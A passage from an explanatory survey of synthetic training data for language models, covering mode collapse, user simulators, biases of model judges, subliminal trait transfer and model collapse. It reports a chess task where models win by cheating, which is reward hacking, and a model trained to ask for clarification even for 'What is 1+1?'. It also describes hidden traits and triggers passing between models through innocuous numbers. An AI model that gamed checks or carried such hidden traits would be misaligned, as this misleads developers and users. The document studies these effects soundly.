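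Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. They labelled the metaphors from 43 of the original models and found that 90.2% of the metaphors used a river, 3.3% involved weaving, and the rest were spread across dozens of rare comparisons. They also object to the baseline. Two answers to one request share a subject, length and style, so their similarity scores about 0.7 even when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do converge, but less than the first comparison suggested.

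Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to the requests they gave the models. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and they might do so nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this with a small group of crowdworkers, but they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models and discarded the results. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the human data they are meant to match. Repetition in model output therefore can't by itself establish that synthetic data misses what people do.

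### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is verbalized sampling, which asks the model for a set of answers with a probability for each. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but a model asked for five jokes with probabilities gives the most typical set, which is varied. On the poems, verbalized sampling kept Tülu's diversity at about 30% after preference training.

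The method also improved training data. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition maths questions each, had another model answer them, and fine-tuned three small models on the results. Before this training, the small models averaged 32.8% on three maths tests. Training on questions requested one at a time, which covered a narrow range, lowered the average to 30.6%. Training on plain lists of questions raised it to 34.3%, and the best version of verbalized sampling raised it to 37.5%. The better results came from changing the prompt, which added almost no cost.

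Evidence from other prompts is less encouraging. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that simple changes to prompts and sampling settings were not enough to restore variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that cast the model as a poet who avoids clichés. Among answers that fitted a single idea, the most effective rewording cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The rewordings mostly moved probability from the most common idea to others the models already used.

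Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would recover only the variety that a model learned in pretraining. The phone company needs data that reflects the variety among its own customers, which may be quite different.

### How far simulated users are from real ones

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 user simulators with real people. They took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat. A model extracted the user's goal from each conversation, and every simulator then pursued those goals in conversation with a fixed assistant.

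Next, a model described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, reacted to answers and gave background. The researchers converted the descriptions into embeddings and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. To check the clusters, they showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

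Let $P(c)$ be the share of real conversations in cluster $c$, and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones. The forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

It averages the log ratio over what real users do, so it is large when the simulator misses common behaviours. The backward divergence swaps the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}$$

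It is large when the simulator invents behaviours that real users rarely show. The Jensen–Shannon divergence captures both faults by comparing each distribution with their average, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

With natural logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. In the phone company's training set, 1% of customers were angry, compared with 15% in real use. If customers fall into only two clusters, angry and not angry, the forward divergence is 0.28, the backward divergence is 0.12 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.04. The forward divergence is larger than the backward one because the main fault is that angry customers are nearly missing from the training set.

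The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from real users for some of the simulators.

| Who played the user | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | .028 | .020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .246 | .466 |
| GPT-5.4 | .248 | .479 |
| humanlm-opinion (8 billion weights, trained as a simulator) | .247 | .531 |
| gemma-4-31B-it | .297 | .545 |
| UserLM-8b (8 billion weights, trained as a simulator) | .349 | .411 |
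| Qwen3.5-2B | .608 | .660 |

Sorting two samples of 5,000 into 500 clusters would produce a divergence of roughly .025 by chance, so the two groups of real users were practically indistinguishable. GPT-5.4's divergence was about nine times theirs on coding and 24 times on writing. UserLM-8b had the lowest divergence on writing, but Mehri and colleagues warn against relying on that result because its developers trained the model on WildChat, the source of the test conversations.

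The KL figures that Mehri and colleagues report must be on a different scale from their Jensen–Shannon figures, since a Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL divergences. The KL figures can still be compared with each other. For GPT-5.4 on coding, they are .261 forward and .265 backward, which suggests that the simulator leaves out about as much human behavior as it makes up.

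The clusters also show which behaviours are missing and which are invented. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro did well at reproducing users who ask for alternatives, reject proposed solutions and point out errors. It rarely reproduced users who write tersely, give orders and treat the exchange as a transaction. It also invented enthusiasm, thanks, greetings and farewells. NVIDIA encountered the same problem and cut polite remarks from its simulated users' messages.

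Bigger models were not reliably better at simulating users, and a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters beat one with 70 billion. Post-training may be part of the problem, since in a preliminary test on writing, the base version of Qwen3.5-4B came closer to real users than the post-trained version.

Some combinations of simulators helped a little. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, the divergence fell to .226 on coding and .459 on writing. On coding, that closed about 9% of the gap between Gemini's figure and the real users'. Pairing Gemini with UserLM-8b lowered the divergence on writing to .401, subject to the same warning, but raised it slightly on coding compared with Gemini alone. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to gemma-4-31B-it raised the divergence on both tasks. Combining two simulators helps only if each supplies behaviour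 that the other lacks, and many of these simulators behaved alike.

The simulators were given only a goal, with no persona or style instructions for the individual user. The figures therefore reflect what models do by default, and a careful developer might get better results.

### Ten thousand synthetic responses and ten thousand real ones

Wu and Khatua's team at Stanford tried careful prompting while building HumanLM, a family of user simulators. *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* describes the team's attempt to train HumanLM on synthetic data, which lasted about a month.

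One example is a Reddit post that asks whether politics and social media are ruining people's lives. A model gave a balanced answer when given a basic prompt. When prompted to behave like a person, it took a side, but for much the same reasons each time. Real commenters mocked the poster, wrote emotionally, or analysed why Reddit had become political. One disagreed, saying that ignoring politics is a privilege many people don't have.

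The team then trained one model on 10,000 synthetic responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm and amount of computing. The reward was BERTScore, which uses embeddings to measure how similar the model's response is to the one in the dataset. The reward rose steadily on the synthetic set but barely moved on the real one, so a developer who looked only at the synthetic run would have concluded that the method worked.

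To explain the difference, Wu and Khatua measured how predictable each kind of response was to Qwen3-8B, which had not trained on either set, by averaging the log-probability it gave each token. Responses from GPT-4o-mini were about as predictable to Qwen as its own, although a different company had trained GPT-4o-mini. Human responses were less predictable on average and varied far more. Wu and Khatua connect these results with the hypothesis that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of the world. On their account, training on synthetic responses teaches a model to stay in a region that all language models already occupy, while training on human responses has to pull it out of that region, which is harder.

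The experiment is good evidence that progress on synthetic users can be misleading. It is weaker evidence that real data trains a better simulator, because the reward hardly improved with real data either. The reward may also have stayed nearly flat because nobody could predict what one particular commenter would say, in which case similarity to a single real response is a poor target. The team then trained on real data, and humanlm-opinion's coding result in Mehri and colleagues' test suggests that this was reasonable, although its writing result was ordinary. Wu and Khatua limit their conclusion to their own case and think a small amount of real data could seed better synthetic data.

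### Queries to a Danish encyclopedia

In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) compared 1,000 real search queries to the Danish National Encyclopedia with three synthetic sets of the same size. For the first set, they gave GPT-5.2 an article, a query style from a fixed taxonomy, and some real queries to imitate. For the other two sets, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the first as short keyword searches and as conversational questions.

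| | Real queries | GPT-5.2's queries | Rewritten as keywords | Rewritten as conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Single words | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 16 words or more | 6.6% | 67.7% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| Well-formed sentences | 21.0% | 65.3% | 38.1% | 97.5% |
| Contain a question mark | 29.8% | 85.5% | 10.6% | 98.7% |

A typical real query is "Menneskets anatomi" (human anatomy), whereas GPT-5.2 was more likely to ask for a yes-or-no answer, with brief reasons, on whether impressionism broke with earlier European painting. The keyword set comes closest to the real queries in average length but, unlike them, has almost no very short or very long queries. A developer who checked only the average would have missed this difference.

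The mismatch changed which search method scored higher. One method has a model write an imaginary answer to every query, then looks for articles that resemble it. Another tries ordinary search first and calls a model only if that finds nothing. On real queries, trying ordinary search first gave better answers, with an average score of 4.08 out of 5 against 3.94. On the synthetic keyword queries, using the model every time scored 0.14 higher. A developer who tested only on those queries would have picked the slower method and given real users worse answers.

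Hussain and Nielbo's main claim is stronger. They say that over 90% of synthetic queries seem to need a model's help, compared with only 27.8% of real ones. The two figures appear to use different rules. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which ordinary search found nothing. By their own counts, ordinary search found sources for about 62% to 79% of the queries in the synthetic sets, so only 21% to 38% of those would need help by the same rule. The change in which system performs best is better evidence that synthetic queries differ from real ones.

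### Paid annotators and rare cases

Developers who favour synthetic data can reply that annotators hired to invent prompts aren't real users either. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues, 2026) used human messages from two sources, trained crowdworkers and users of a real travel-planning assistant. When a model restated the messages in its own words, its wording overlapped more with the crowdworkers' than with the users'. The scores were 7.4 and 4.1 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. The users' shorter sentences may account for some of the difference. Paying people to play customers could still leave the phone company with some of the same gaps as using a generator. If the crowdworkers use chatbots, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected, the company would also be paying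 human prices for model output. The evidence on coverage supports collecting data from users much more than it supports hiring people to imitate them.

User logs have gaps too. In the travel assistant's training data, more than half of the messages expressed the same intent (what the user wanted to do), and four intents had fewer than 35 examples each. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues generated a balanced alternative from written definitions of the intents, with no human examples, and trained intent classifiers on either the human or the synthetic data. With a small Llama model as the classifier, synthetic data raised the average F1 score, which counts every intent equally, from .728 to .788, but lowered accuracy, which depends mostly on the common intents, from .843 to .765. A second classifier did worse on both measures with synthetic data. A generator can therefore supply examples of intents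 that are rare in a log, though it may represent the common ones less well than the log does.

Using real messages for common situations and synthetic ones for rare situations can badly hurt performance on the rare ones. When Abbasiantaeb and colleagues used synthetic data for only two intents and human data for the others, the F1 score on those two was .38, compared with .84 when all the data was synthetic. They think the classifier learned to identify the two intents by the generator's style instead of the meaning of the messages. If every message from a frightened customer in the phone company's training set is synthetic and every other message is real, its assistant might learn to treat good punctuation as a sign of fear. The company could reduce the risk by varying the style of the synthetic messages and adding synthetic examples of ordinary complaints.

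### What personas and taxonomies fix

Persona Hub showed that personas can produce enough variety to teach mathematics, but representing users also requires variety in how people write. To separate style from subject matter, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues varied whether the generator received topics, such as a destination and a number of travellers, and whether it received writing styles, such as slang, bare keywords or aggressive demands. With 1,000 dialogues of each kind, the Llama classifier correctly identified the intent of 66% of the real travel messages when the generator had received neither, 72% with topics, 75% with styles and 72% with both. For the other classifier, topics alone lowered accuracy from 63% to 60%, while styles alone raised it to 66%. Giving the generator a taxonomy of writing styles is therefore an easy way to improve the data, at least for sorting messages by intent.

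Giving a model a persona doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour. Zhang and colleagues gave each model the persona of a real participant and had it respond to someone trying to persuade it to donate to Save the Children. With ordinary prompting, the models' donations were distributed quite differently from the participants'. Verbalized sampling brought the distributions closer, and GPT-4.1 then did as well as a small model fine-tuned on real conversations, though its replies were still more complex than people's.

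Personas and taxonomies work best on gaps that the developer can name. Hussain and Nielbo's generator had real examples and a taxonomy of query styles, but it wrote no single-word queries. A developer who knew that 8.8% of real queries were single words could set a quota for them. That number has to come from real users, so developers correct synthetic sets against logs after launch.

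## Whether model-written answers and labels are accurate enough

A dataset can cover everything that customers write and still pair their messages with bad answers or wrong labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that people's preference labels have high noise and low bias, while models' labels have low noise and high bias. Noise is error that varies from one label to the next, and bias is error in the same direction every time. For preference data, *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that an AI judge prefers an answer and the probability that a person does.

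### What averaging removes

Suppose one of the phone company's replies deserves 6 out of 10. Annotators' scores for it average 6, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A judge's scores average 7, with a standard deviation of only half a point. If the company averages $n$ independent scores, the expected squared error is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $b$ is the bias and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single score.

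| Scores averaged | Squared error, annotators | Squared error, judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

If the company can afford only one score per reply, it should use the judge. With four scores per reply, the annotators are slightly more accurate. With 100, their error is 25 times smaller than the judge's, which hardly changes as scores are added.

Training also averages out random label errors when each reply gets a single label, because a reward model fits one pattern to thousands of similar pairs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that neural networks often tolerate many random label errors, but that ordinary training does not remove errors that all lean in the same direction. A very large set of cheap labels can therefore make up for random errors, but the model will still learn the bias.

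### Agreement with itself and with people

Qwen3-32B voted 32 times on each synthetic pair it labelled in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, and its votes were highly consistent. On average, 91.9% of the votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority for that pair, compared with 88.1% for summaries. These figures measure only the noise in the votes, so a judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100% even if that answer was often worse.

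Measuring bias requires comparing a model's judgments with people's, which the researchers did only for gpt-oss-20b, the separate judge that scored the finished models. Two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons per task, and the table breaks down the results.

| Who agreed with whom | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-20b and the first person | 72% | 78% |
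| gpt-oss-20b and the second person | 76% | 66% |

With so few comparisons, each figure could be off by 10 points or more, and none applies to Qwen3-32B. We don't know how often its training labels match people's judgments, and we can't infer that from its 91.9%.

Two models can also agree with each other for poor reasons. On helpfulness, gpt-oss-20b agreed 84% of the time with a newer judge, Qwen3.8-27B, which looks better than its agreement with people. But if most verdicts go the same way, two judges will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

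$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.44 between the two models, compared with 0.43 and 0.50 between gpt-oss-20b and the two people, so most of the apparent advantage disappears.

People often disagree too. Banerjee and colleagues report that the crowdworkers and researchers behind Anthropic's helpfulness data agreed 63% of the time. A model judge that differs from one annotator on a quarter of pairs may only be choosing differently on close calls, but the differences are harmful when they follow a pattern.

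### What judges favour

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) looked for such patterns by giving five judges pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In one set, one answer was padded to nearly three times the length of the other. In another, the answers had identical content, but one used markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists. The table shows the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other answer, so zero means no preference.

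| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may differ. For four of the five, the preference for markdown was the largest bias or close to it. To check whether readers also find markdown clearer, two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. If the phone company used one of those judges, its assistant would come to use more bullet points, whether or not customers wanted them.

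Length is less of a worry than it first appears, because the five judges can recognise when it is useful. When Soumik cut answers off partway, each judge preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. However, three of them also favour padded answers.

Studies disagree on whether model judges favor an answer because of its position. Soumik found almost no preference for the answer shown first, with scores of 0.04 or less. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested older open models from four families and found that swapping the order of the answers reversed 55.4% of verdicts. For Gemma 2, the figure was 78.8%. A judge that chose at random would reverse only half the time, so the order must have influenced these judges' verdicts.

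The two studies used different tests as well as different models. Soumik's position test used two copies of the same answer, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie. Awuni and colleagues used different answers, and position can affect the verdict more when a judge has to choose between them. NVIDIA's remedy, keeping a pair only if both orders give the same winner, still works on judges like these, but it would discard more than half of the data.

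A judge may also favour answers from its own model family. This is hard to measure because a good model's answers win often with any judge. In Awuni and colleagues' test, the Qwen judge gave 62.0% of its support to Qwen's answers when they competed, while the other families' judges gave them 54.4%. Only the difference, 7.6 points, depends on the judge. Across the four families, this difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

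Judge models assigned text from their own model family about twice the probability per token that they assigned other text. Adjusting for this difference reduced their favouritism towards their own family's text by 61%, so much of it may be a preference for predictable wording.

Other work casts doubt on own-family bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no own-family preference in a test with answers from three models. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may pick its own wrong answer only because the question is too hard for it. A fair test has to check whether the judge would pick a similar model's wrong answer just as often. Own-family bias is probably real for some judges, but it is much smaller than the bias towards markdown.

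### Why adding judges helps so little

If different judges had unrelated biases, a vote among them would cancel many of the errors. The benefit depends on how far their errors coincide. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\rho$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. It compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority verdict of 100 people on each item. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Together they were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All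 nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

Human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on Kohli's three datasets. People also tend to make the same errors as each other, but less than these models do, which supports a modest version of Lambert's rule.

Even accurate model judges tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on a benchmark of preference pairs. Although the models came from three different companies, their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

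Hossain and colleagues raised the number of effective votes to 3.8 by adding three Gemini models and five small open ones. On the same benchmark, this lowered the majority's accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5% because the new votes were more independent but more often wrong. On a safety dataset where the three leading judges averaged only 71%, the larger panel scored 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for the panel of three. A developer needs some labels it already trusts to tell which panel to use.

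### Labels and answers from people

The other half of Lambert's rule, that human labels have little bias, also needs qualifying. Annotators share a bias toward typical text, and *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes other biases in Anthropic's preference data. When reviewers relabelled 100 random pairs without seeing the original labels, they disagreed with 13 of the originals in a check for length bias and 33 in a check for sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement). Among pairs that an automatic method flagged as suspicious, the winning answers included excessive apologies and a personal tone.

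The phone company's annotators might therefore favor apologies too, as its judge does. Hiring more annotators may not help if they all work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* warns that such conditions can bias many raters in the same direction on the same kinds of prompt, and that collecting more labels then reduces random noise without correcting the bias.

Preference data can also come from people who weren't asked to judge helpfulness. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers preferences from Reddit scores. It treats one comment as better than another on the same post if it was written later and still scored higher. Training on this dataset left all of Banerjee and colleagues' models below their starting point.

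The researchers suggest several causes. A Reddit comment's score depends on its visibility, humour and fit with the forum's customs as well as its helpfulness. The texts are also forum comments, so fine-tuning on them makes a model write less like an assistant. Models trained on this data also varied more in answer length than any others in the experiment, perhaps because the examples had no consistent style.

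Banerjee and colleagues tried to clean the data by keeping only four question-and-answer forums, requiring the winner to have more than twice the loser's score, and using one pair per post. None of this closed the gap with HelpSteer3, and they conclude that the problem is the preference signal rather than the topics. But these steps didn't remove the forum style, which could explain the failure equally well. Under either explanation, data written and voted on entirely by people made the models worse.

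Developers also cannot be sure that the people they pay to write text write it themselves. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, reran a summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They used workers' keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model.

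*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that the rate of model use among crowd workers was about 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use models, and making it harder by measures such as disabling copy and paste, cut that rate roughly in half. But summaries from workers who were asked not to use a model contained fewer of the essential keywords. Summaries written with models were good but similar to one another.

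Both estimates are from ChatGPT's first year and concern a task that suits chatbots unusually well, so they are weak evidence about the rate among specialists in 2026. But they show how human data can lose the independence that averaging depends on. If a third of the annotators consult the same chatbot, their errors will coincide, as the errors of judge models do.

### Faults that no single example contains

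A model can learn faults from synthetic data even when every answer is good and every label is right. In 2026 Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic conversations that displayed traits from a short written list. To teach one trait, appropriate agency, the team generated conversations in which the user made a vague request and the assistant asked what the user meant. Each conversation was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

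The examples fitted the rule "ask when the request is vague" and the simpler rule "always ask" equally well. The phone company could make the same mistake by generating 1,000 complaints that lack an account number and having the assistant ask for it each time. A reviewer who read the conversations one by one would approve them all. The company would need to add complaints that include the number, so that the assistant also learns when not to ask.

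Google DeepMind now looks for such patterns in three steps. First, a model scans batches of conversations and lists whatever recurs in their structure, rhetoric or behaviour. A clustering step then merges duplicates and drops any pattern that only one scan found. Finally, a model counts how often each remaining pattern appears in a larger sample, once with a loose definition and once with a strict one. A person can use the counts to decide whether a pattern should be that common, for example whether a third of all answers should open the same way.

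The team tested whether filtering the synthetic data based on these counts would change the model's answers. Two patterns each appeared in more than 20% of the data: an opening that validated the user's feelings, and a first sentence that directly agreed or disagreed with the user. For each pattern, the team removed the examples containing it and retrained the model. The share of the model's answers that opened with validation fell from 26% to 20%, and the share that opened with direct agreement or disagreement fell from 52% to 41%.

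More than three-quarters of each habit therefore remained. The model may also have learned the habits from the rest of the training mixture, or the filter may have missed milder cases. Google DeepMind had suspected that validating openings made the model more likely to endorse a user's delusions, but filtering them out did not change its score on a test of that. The test would not have detected the change in the model's style, so it is worth inspecting the data as well as the finished model.

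Simple word counts catch some repetition with less computation. Banerjee and colleagues discarded any synthetic text containing a five-word sequence that appeared in more than 5% of the set. This removed many of the helpfulness conversations, because the generator reused a few templates regardless of the persona it received. The filter is crude. They print one conversation it kept and one it discarded, and both begin "I've been thinking a lot". Word counts would also miss a thousand requests for clarification if each were phrased differently.

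### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Model-written text can also have a fault that leaves no pattern a reader could find. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

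The researchers created a "teacher" by telling an ordinary chat model in its instructions that it loved, for example, owls. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers, discarded any output that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and kept 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on those examples and asked it for its favourite animal. For comparison, they fine-tuned a control student on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction.

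Students often acquired their teacher's preference, and the effect was largest for politicians. A Qwen control student gave Donald Trump's name in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured him. Filtering the numbers by content could not have prevented this. A simple classifier trained to distinguish a teacher's numbers from the control numbers scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50.

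*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect in terms of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. An instruction to love cats shifts the activations in a particular direction, which makes the model talk about cats and, as a side effect, slightly changes which random numbers it picks. During fine-tuning, the student can reproduce those numbers most easily by learning the same shift, so it picks up the love of cats too.

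Blank and colleagues tested this by cancelling the shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, which removed nearly all of the effect. Applying the shift directly, with no instruction about cats, also produced the effect. The account also explains why the teacher and student usually need to come from the same base model, since the same direction means something else in another model. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, for instance, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

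The effect is also fragile. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral, a French model, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared in open models when they updated all of the weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 13% when the system prompt was empty, close to the 9% of an untrained model.

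Fragile effects can still matter because many teams, including Banerjee and colleagues, use LoRA. Students can also pick up more than preferences from their teachers. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 44%, and to 60% when the researchers trained only the attention layers of both models. A control student stayed at 27%. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never for prompts with men's names.

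A judge's hidden preference can also pass to the model it scores, though so far only weakly. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), small models wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge told or trained to love one animal scored this text. The score was the probability the judge gave the text, which is simpler than a real judge's verdict. The small models' preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 settings. But a typical shift changed the relative odds of two animals' names by only about 7%, and the animals the models named hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

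The obvious precaution for a developer is to use a generator and a judge built on a different base model from the student's, but this conflicts with some of the most effective methods. On-policy data comes from the student itself, and NVIDIA's specialised teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra were versions of the model they taught. Lambert notes that distillation from token probabilities normally needs both models to divide text into the same tokens, which is partly why it is common within a laboratory's own family of models. Developers who use these methods should at least be sure that the teacher has no traits they don't want the student to acquire.

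### Where a program can check the answer

For some data, a program such as a software test or a proof checker can check the answers, so the developer doesn't need to rely on a judge or an annotator. Suppose the phone company's generator calculates 1,000 roaming charges and gets 600 right. The billing program would pass exactly those 600. A judge that is 92% accurate on both right and wrong answers would pass 552 of the right ones and 32 of the wrong ones, so 5.5% of the surviving examples would teach a mistake. More votes from the same judge would not remove these mistakes, because they are the kinds it misses.

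That guarantee covers only what the check tests. Dubiński and colleagues also used a chess task in which the model faced an engine too strong to beat without cheating, for instance by overwriting the position of the pieces. A program that checked only the final board would count those wins as successes, and training on them would teach the model to cheat. Proof checkers have a milder version of this problem, because they can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the formal statement matches the intended question.

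Checks on correctness also miss the other faults described in this section. All 600 correct roaming answers could open with the same apology. The number sequences in the subliminal experiments passed their format check but still carried the trait.

Much of what the phone company wants can't be checked by a program, such as whether a reply is tactful, or whether a worried customer should hear about the complaints procedure before the refund policy. A rubric can help by splitting the judgment into parts. The company's program can then verify that a reply quotes the right tariff and promises no refund, leaving only the tone to a judge. Manning's *Synthetic Data*, the publisher's summary of Lambert's chapter, describes such criteria as nearly verifiable, but a judge still has to apply the ones the program can't check, with whatever biases it has.

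For those, the company needs a set of pairs that its own staff have judged, and the biases it can find depend on the size of the set. With 500 pairs, the measured agreement between staff and judge would have a margin of error of about 4 points. That is precise enough to detect a preference for markdown like the one Soumik measured, provided the set includes enough pairs that differ in formatting. A set of that size could easily miss a preference of 3 or 4 points for the judge's own family, and the company would need several thousand pairs to be confident of finding it.

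## Whether training on model output degrades later models

A flawed synthetic dataset can do more damage if the model trained on it is then used to generate training data for its successor. Suppose a phone company retrains its assistant every month on the replies it sent the month before. Each version would inherit the last one's errors and add some of its own. Researchers agree that this loop can cause model collapse, but disagree about whether developers' usual methods resemble it closely enough for collapse to be a concern.

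### Nine generations of a small model

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens for each. This gave them a synthetic dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation of the model. They repeated this for nine generations.

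In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m on real text, then trained later generations on model output. They scored each generation by its perplexity on real text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after. Later generations that trained only on model output scored 20 to 28 points worse than that, but they stayed well below 115, so they still learned much of the task. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training set, the models got only slightly worse. Those models also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not be the only reason they did better.

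The models' output drifted towards text to which the first model assigned high probability, though a small part became so odd that the first model would almost never have produced it. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Rare cases disappear first because a finite sample can easily miss them. Suppose one of the phone company's 1,000 training messages comes from a customer who fears a former partner. If a model learns the proportions perfectly and generates 1,000 new messages, the chance that none is of this kind is $(1-\tfrac{1}{1000})^{1000}$, or about 37%. A model trained only on those messages can't recover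 the case. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) gives a formula by which a kind of message that appears once has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, while one that appears 20 times has a 97% chance.

### A normal curve refitted to its own samples

The same loss of variety occurs in a much simpler generator, a normal curve. Draw $n$ numbers from a curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, fit a new curve to them, then draw the next $n$ numbers from the new curve. The usual fit sets the new variance to the average squared distance from the sample's own mean $\bar{x}$:

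$$\sigma_{t+1}^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)^2-(\bar{x}-\mu)^2$$

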